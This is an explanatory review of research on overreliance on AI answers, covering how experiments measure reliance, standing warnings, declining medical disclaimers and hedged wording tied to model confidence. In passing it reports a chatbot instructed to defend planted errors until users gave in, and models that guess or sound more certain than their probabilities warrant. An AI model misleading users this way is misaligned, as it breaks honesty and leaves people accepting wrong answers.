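# Interface designs that reduce overreliance on AI answers, and the evidence for them

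## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's answer when the answer is wrong. Researchers have studied it in decision aids, which recommend a diagnosis, a loan decision or a label for an image and leave the final choice to a person. It also occurs with chatbots based on large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word and can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one. To reduce overreliance, designers can put a warning beside the answer, word the answer less confidently, mark its uncertain passages, attach an explanation, or add a step that the user must complete before accepting it. Any of these designs can appear to succeed or fail depending on what an experiment measures.

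The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting an AI answer that is right. A person who accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones shows appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the same case-by-case definition but notes that the literature has not settled on one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the term only when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define over-reliance across a whole set of answers, as agreeing with the AI more often than the AI is right. By that definition, someone who agrees with 80 of 100 answers from an AI that is right 80 times is not over-relying, even if they accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected 20 right ones.

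Even the case-by-case definition assumes that a person could, in principle, spot at least some of the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors follow no recognisable pattern, even a careful person cannot tell them from correct answers. The best policy is then to follow the AI always if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate.

### Reliance and trust

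Reliance is behavior that an observer can record. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still sees the adviser's recommendation as the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

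In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire can therefore show that a warning made people more suspicious of an AI, but not that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers or kept accepting the right ones.

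### Two experimental designs

Most experiments on reliance use one of two designs. In the concurrent design, participants see the question and the AI's answer together, then decide. In the sequential design, they first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty used the sequential design and four used the concurrent one, including some that used both.

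The concurrent design is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot, but it makes agreement hard to interpret. A participant whose final answer matches a correct AI answer may have followed the AI or may have already known the answer. Asking participants to answer alone first removes that ambiguity. Researchers can also use those first answers to calculate a benchmark for how accurate the best possible combination of the person's and the AI's information would have been. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes this use.

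However, people asked for a first answer may stick to it, many real decisions don't include this step, and the step may change the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment that had compared the two designs, with an AI that was right about 59% of the time. Participants who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate. Answering first thus works as a mild cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance, so sequential experiments may understate how readily people accept an answer shown from the start.

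From the sequential design Schemmer and colleagues derive two ratios. They call the first *relative AI reliance*:

> wrong first answers that the participant changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

The other is *relative self-reliance*:

> right first answers that the participant kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

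Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw plain advice switched to right advice in 29.6% of the cases where they needed it and resisted wrong advice in 71.9% of the cases where they should have.

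Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but a high score on one ratio is hard to interpret without the other. Participants resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time and gave in to it 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. They seem to have kept their first answer in about seven cases out of ten, whether or not the AI was right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

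The ratios also exclude every case where the participant's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is reasonable for measurement, but it misses one kind of overreliance. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement may convince the person that the answer is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

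### Why fewer accepted errors can mean worse decisions

An example shows why experiments need separate results for right and wrong AI answers. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. With interface A, users accept 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With interface B, which has a feature meant to make users more careful, they accept 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Because the questions are yes-or-no, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

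| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 78% |
| Users' final accuracy | 82% | 78% |

Interface B cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points but lowers accuracy from 82% to 78%, below the 80% that users would have reached by accepting every answer. Accuracy falls because B prevents four wrong acceptances but causes eight wrong rejections. Readers of a study that reported only overreliance would miss this loss. If the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, the same shift in acceptance rates would have raised accuracy. Even with the results here, B would be the better interface where accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one.

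Users were more reluctant to accept answers under B than under A, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grows from 25 points under A to 35 under B. However, acceptance of right answers under A is already close to its ceiling, and such a gap can widen merely because people accept fewer answers overall. Signal detection theory offers a standard correction, which measures the ability to distinguish right from wrong answers separately from the general readiness to accept them. On its usual scale, in standard deviations, users score 1.12 under A and 1.04 under B.

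The framework of Schoeffer and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculate the range of possible final accuracy for any AI accuracy and agreement rate. With this AI, an agreement rate of 90% allows a final accuracy of 70% to 90%, and a rate of 78% allows 58% to 98%. B brings agreement close to 80%, the only level at which a perfect score is possible, but users still do worse than before.

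Published studies are poorly suited to detecting such cases. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance as a measure and only eight reported under-reliance. The opposite distortion is also possible, where the overall share of appropriate decisions rises without a measurable drop in over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised that share by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher share is not evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

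### Why people skip the check

Much overreliance begins with a check that the user did not make. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the check would have cost. A simple rule captures the trade-off: a check pays only if

> cost of the check < chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss the error would cause

Suppose checking an AI answer takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error takes an hour to repair. If the AI is wrong in one answer out of ten, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of repair, so it is worth making. If the AI is wrong in only one answer out of fifty, the check saves 0.96 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. A user who skips it is then behaving sensibly, even though they will occasionally accept a wrong answer. An interface that shortens the check to thirty seconds, for example by linking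 the claim to the exact passage that supports it, makes checking worthwhile again.

Formal models refine the rule but keep its basic form. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error must then redo the task, so the relevant loss is the harm avoided minus the effort of the extra work. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a closely related inequality for chains of AI agents, where checks take computing effort and human impatience plays no part.

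People decide whether to check an answer based on how often they believe the AI is wrong. A user who thinks it is wrong once in fifty answers, when it is actually wrong once in ten, will skip a check that would have saved almost three minutes net. In the model of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a worker who trusts the AI too much may stop checking entirely, and the loss from trusting it too much exceeds the loss from trusting it too little by the same factor. There is some evidence that people do weigh the time a check takes against the harm from a mistake. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people overrely less when a mistake would matter, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

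Other research describes users who hardly deliberate. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without scrutinising it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. The two-process account of thinking, popularised by Daniel Kahneman, may explain this. It distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning, and on this view a fluent answer seems right intuitively, so the user accepts it before starting to reason deliberately. Shaw and Nave describe a more extreme case, *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI answer with so little scrutiny that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary offloading, such as leaving spelling to a spell-checker, which is a rational way to save effort.

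*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people. Participants could consult an AI assistant while working on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Accurate advice improved their results, but faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer.

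The two explanations suggest different designs. If users skip checks because checking takes too much effort, designers can make it easier. If users accept an answer before they think of checking it, an easier check will go unused unless something interrupts them first. Both explanations are probably true of most people at different moments, so it is hard to predict from theory alone which design will work.

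### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance require participants to give an answer. In ordinary life, people can also decline to answer. Five experiments from 2026 suggest that they almost stop doing so once an AI answer is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted even a tentative guess as an answer.

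In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could choose whether to consult the model, while in the last its answer appeared automatically beside every question. Experiments 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

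| Experiment | Participants | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the conditions where no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, people with AI were also more confident when no money was at stake, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6 for people without it.

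Money helped a little. In experiment 2, where participants read the payment rule once at the start, money made no significant difference to how often they withheld an answer. In experiment 3, where a reminder accompanied every question, money raised withholding from 2% to 8% among people with AI. Participants also used the AI less often when money was at stake, 4.93 times out of six compared with 5.44 in experiment 2, and 4.53 compared with 5.27 in experiment 3. Right answers in the AI groups rose from 10% to 17% in experiment 1, from 11% to 16% in experiment 2, and from 7% to 14% in experiment 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but none of the three experiments supported this.

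This partly fits the cost rule, since people were more careful when errors lost them more money. But people with AI and money at stake still did worse than people with neither. In experiment 2, the reported rates imply an average loss over the six questions of about 8 cents for people without AI and about 38 cents for people with it. Under the payment scheme, answering makes money on average only if the person is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate. But that estimate was too high, and bigger payments alone would not necessarily correct it.

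How much of this counts as poor judgement is open to dispute. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was almost always wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation. But their design controls only how accurate the AI was, not how accurate participants thought it was. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has a decent reason to believe it about one more. Newer models would also have given better advice. The three the team tried (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. All five experiments used the same six questions, and nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually correct. The experiments do show that people failed to detect a run of wrong answers, even when they could say "I don't know" without penalty and faced a small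 fine for errors.

### What users do before they accept a wrong answer

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the participants who overrode the AI had looked anything up. Logs of what users do on screen can show more of how they reach their answers, and suit longer conversations, where there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot to rank 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen.

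The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, including eleven altered facts in the article summary and twenty false details about Copenhagen. For these two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. They then split the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar stretches, and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance.

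In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. The high-overreliance groups never started with a period of reading the task page before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds, looking up one item after another, whereas others read the reply once and then did the ranking themselves. Some participants edited by moving large blocks of text to obvious places on the page, while others placed the cursor on particular words and changed them.

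The last pattern is the most instructive, though only nine people showed it. They paused for a long time over the ranking task, evidently in some doubt, and then typed a follow-up question to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its ranking, and they accepted it. One heavy relier reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me." Neither automation bias nor the high effort of checking quite explains this behavior, because these users had noticed that something was off and had spent effort on it. But asking the same system again doesn't verify its answer, because it adds no evidence beyond the AI's own assertion. A design that makes people hesitate may gain nothing if the easiest next step is to ask the chatbot another question.

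Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors when challenged, so participants could not get it to correct them by questioning it. The patterns are also correlations. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so rapid copying may reflect time pressure as much as misplaced trust in the chatbot. Liu and colleagues suggest that an interface could detect such behaviour and intervene only when it occurs, for instance by marking names and numbers in a passage that the user has just pasted. They did not build such a system, and they consider their dataset too small to train a model to predict overreliance.

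## Warnings and hedged wording

The simplest way to discourage overreliance is to tell users that the AI can be wrong. ChatGPT does this with a line under the chat box that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A standing warning like this is easy to add, but because it appears with every answer, it can't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A standing warning might still change behaviour. It could correct a user's general belief about how often the AI errs, although "can make mistakes" gives no error rate and applies equally to an AI that gets one answer in five wrong and one that gets one in five thousand wrong. It could also remind the user to check an answer, but the user would then learn about that answer from the check, not from the warning. A user who becomes warier without checking will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

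### Trials of the standing warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could revise their choice. One group saw the warning prominently displayed with the feedback, and the other did not. Students switched to the AI's diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

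The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32% in the warned group. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the notice halved or doubled switching. It also provides little evidence about overreliance. The researchers wrote every case to include signs of both diagnoses, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students trusted ChatGPT so little to begin with that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance on it. The students kept their first diagnosis about five times out of six. A warning could have more effect on people who accept nearly everything, like the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments. The warning may have led students to put in more effort. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with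 the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

General warnings have not done much better in other trials. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments relevant to AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as a company's service chatbot or a medical assistant. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy and have the weakest and most mixed effects. Their review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and a warning can change how much people doubt an answer without changing how much they rely on it. In a study they cite by Spearing and colleagues, a message that AI is an unreliable source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated. Bo and colleagues tested a persistent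 disclaimer alongside other designs, and the disclaimer also generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

Most of the experiments in the review measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is hard to tell whether people overlooked it, disbelieved it, or believed it but found checking too much trouble.

A fixed notice can work better if it names the kinds of answer that tend to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system usually fails helped people detect its errors in three domains. Someone who has read that a system often gets dates wrong, for example, has a reason to check the dates and leave the rest. But the developer has to know where the system fails to write such a notice, which is harder for general-purpose chatbots because they answer questions about almost anything.

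Organisations may have legal reasons to keep a general warning that does little for users, but Blanchard and colleagues observe that even this legal protection seems limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. An organisation may also weaken its warning by advertising the same system as reliable.

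### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also put a general warning inside the answer, such as a statement before medical information that they are not doctors. Newer models do this less often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models from five companies, three times each, in early 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the AI was not a medical professional or not a substitute for one. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

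Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for answers about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure is less certain. The rates reported for the four models from 2025 average about 10%. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images.

Other studies found much higher rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found them in only 1–2% of the same model's answers about chest X-rays by late 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covered low back pain and included newer models such as ChatGPT 5, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions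 but only 28% of answers about images. The rate evidently depends heavily on the question and on what the researchers count as a disclaimer.

The definition of a disclaimer matters most when an answer recommends seeing a doctor. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a disclaimer, because it isn't about the AI's own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases. So although statements such as "I am not a doctor" have become rare, the models still nearly always recommended seeing a professional, at least when patients described symptoms.

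Advice to see a doctor can be useful without indicating whether the rest of the answer is correct. The same seems true of the disclaimers that remain. Sharma and colleagues found them more often with images that showed serious disease, which reflects the danger to the patient rather than the chance of an error. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared how often answers carried a disclaimer with how often they were potentially harmful, across ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the two had almost no linear correlation.

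It is not known why companies let the disclaimers disappear. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, suspects that they want to win users' trust and increase use. Developers may also have judged disclaimers less necessary as models improved, since Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately gave fewer of them (r = −0.64). They consider the decline a danger to patients and want disclaimers to be mandatory. However, they counted phrases in answers and did not observe readers, and the weak results for standing warnings give some reason to doubt that restoring the disclaimers would change much.

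### How a hedge can carry information

A hedge, unlike a standing warning, accompanies only some answers, so its usefulness depends on which ones. Suppose an AI again gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 12 of its 80 right ones.

| Type of notice | Answers that carry it | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | 100 | 20% | – |
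| Hedges on a random half of answers | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Hedges on 12 wrong and 12 right answers | 24 | 50% | 11% |

In the last row, a user who checks only the hedged answers examines about a quarter of all answers and could catch more than half of the errors, but has less reason to check the rest. Hedges on a random half of the answers carry no more information than the standing warning, so any effect they have must come from their wording or from the interruption. An experiment with random hedges can therefore isolate the effect of wording.

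### Kim and colleagues' test of wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory or immediately with a search engine. Three of the four groups saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chosen the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

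The study compared four groups. One had no AI, and a second saw AI answers without hedges. In the third, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In the fourth, a randomly chosen half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…". Everyone could use the web and any other source, and those with AI could also open the links in its answers.

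| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

Kim and colleagues estimated each row with its own statistical model, so the last two rows do not average exactly to the one above them. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same directions, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment did not establish that first-person wording is better.

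An exploratory analysis separated the results for right and wrong AI answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people gave its answer 67.0% of the time. People with no AI got the same questions wrong 35.3% of the time, so access to the AI added about 32 percentage points of error. First-person hedges removed about 15 of those points, with no loss where the AI was right. This is odd, because the hedges were random and gave no clue about which answers were wrong.

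The likely explanation is that the hedging led participants to check the answers and find the errors themselves. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own web search for 34.1% of the questions where the AI hedged and 23.0% of those where it didn't. They reported using the AI's answer for 57.4% and 73.2%, respectively. Thirteen participants across the two hedged groups wrote that the AI's uncertainty led them to search for themselves, and eleven wrote that it led them to the links, although recorded clicks on the links did not rise. Where people cannot look anything up, the same wording might make them more suspicious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

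People without AI were more accurate and faster than people who saw unhedged answers, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13. Kim and colleagues caution that this reflects an AI that was right only half the time. If the accuracy rates in the table's last two rows stayed the same but the AI were right on 80% of questions, overall accuracy would be about 75% without AI, 77% with unhedged answers and 82% with first-person hedges. The rates would probably change somewhat, because people who use a better system have less reason to search.

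#### Hedged and unhedged answers within each group

Hedges placed at random look worse when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within the same group. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92–93% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

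An impersonal hedge raised users' accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right, so it helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is around 70%. Current systems are right well above both rates on most everyday questions, so adding hedges to their answers at random would probably do net harm. To do more good than harm, hedges have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

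The table also shows that the impersonal hedge made the larger difference on individual answers, which complicates the idea that first-person hedges are stronger. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were more careful even when no hedge appeared. They resisted 43.6% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" in some answers may have lowered their overall opinion of the system. Participants' comments fit this explanation. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. But these are small differences between subgroups, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether seeing hedges on some answers made people more careful with unhedged ones.

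First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, their intention to use it averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant called the AI "very non-committal". The AI hedged on half its answers, which would frustrate most users, and a well-calibrated system would hedge much less often. Still, a company that judged hedges only by customer satisfaction might reject the wording that reduced overreliance most.

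### What models' probabilities reveal and what users believe

A system can hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong only if it has some measure of its own reliability. Language models have such a measure, but users rarely see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal measure with users' impressions of the models' reliability in experiments with 301 people. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions with short answers.

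For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the token probability of the letter it chose, after scaling the probabilities of A to D to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's written explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

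Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence:

> calibration error = the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band

If a user is 90% confident in fifty answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in another fifty, of which 50% are right, the gaps are 30 and 10 points, and the error is their average, 20 points. By this measure, people's confidence was much less accurate than the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

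People can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The researchers therefore also measured how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.50 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

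| | Model's token probabilities | People reading the usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but readers received almost none of that information. A score of 0.75 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher probability a quarter of the time. Hedges that matched these probabilities would therefore still leave some wrong answers unmarked and cast doubt on some right ones.

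#### The effects of hedge strength and answer length

In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to word each explanation as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied its length. People's confidence rose with each step in stated certainty, for all three models and both types of question. Readers evidently notice how strong a hedge is, so a system can express more than two levels of doubt.

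People also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at spotting errors in them. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the barest, which gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, nine. The discrimination score was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the barest. A long, fluent answer can therefore offset the hedge that introduces it, and shortening an uncertain answer may be as useful as adding "I'm not sure".

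Steyvers and colleagues then used the responses they had already collected to examine the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the strength of the hedge happened to fit the token probability, such as a "not sure" explanation for a low-probability answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than it had been with the usual explanations, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence by optimising on their own data, but report that the exact values made little difference.

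Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI, but it did not improve the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across these experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

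Hedges improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where they were placed at random but participants had access to the web. They did not improve decisions in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where they were well placed but participants had only their own knowledge and the AI's answer to go on. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but together they suggest that a hedge helps when the user can respond to the doubt it raises by checking the answer or declining to act on it. An investor or a patient who learns that an answer is shaky can wait, which isn't possible on a four-option question that requires an answer.

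#### Words or numbers

Verbal hedges fit into ordinary conversation, and Kim and colleagues cite research that found people often prefer them to numbers and consider them more intuitive. But hedges are vague, because "somewhat sure" could mean 55% to one reader and 80% to another. A system cannot be strictly calibrated unless its words correspond to definite probabilities. A percentage or a colour scale can express finer differences, but people, including experts, often misread numerical probabilities.

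Small changes in wording can also affect reliance. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied on an AI called ShapeBot to different degrees depending on whether it spoke in the first or third person and whether it "thinks" or "knows". Hedges are harder to interpret in long answers, because "I'm not sure" at the top of six paragraphs could apply to any sentence in them. Steyvers and colleagues tested only questions with short or multiple-choice answers, and say it remains open whether their results extend to longer answers.

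### How a model comes to hedge

A chatbot produces the words "I'm not sure" in the same way as any others. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one. The confidence expressed in the text may therefore not match the probability the model gave the answer. For example, a model can write "the answer is definitely C" after giving C a probability of 0.46, because the phrase is a likely continuation of the text. Token probabilities are also an imperfect guide to truth. In free text, a correct statement can have a low probability because there are many other ways to phrase it.

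A developer can make hedges more informative by first reading the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, then instructing it to write the answer with a matching degree of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues used this method, which takes two requests to the model instead of one. Asking a model to state its confidence takes less work, but research they cite found this less accurate than reading the probabilities.

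Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses, neither of which they tested, for why models tend to sound more certain than their probabilities warrant. First, developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings, in which people choose the answer they prefer from several. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so this training may favour convincing answers whether or not they are right. Second, once a model has produced an answer, the text it writes next is likely to support that answer, much as people come to think better of an option after choosing it. If the second hypothesis is right, asking a model to reason before it answers should reduce the problem.

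Scoring can also discourage models from expressing doubt. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right then gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing instead of admitting doubt. Developers who select models by such scores will end up choosing models that guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%, the same threshold as in Marcoccia and colleagues' ten-cent payment scheme. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues more broadly that developers should make calibration a primary target of both evaluation and optimisation, because many failures that researchers usually study separately are forms of miscalibration.

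### How often current models guess

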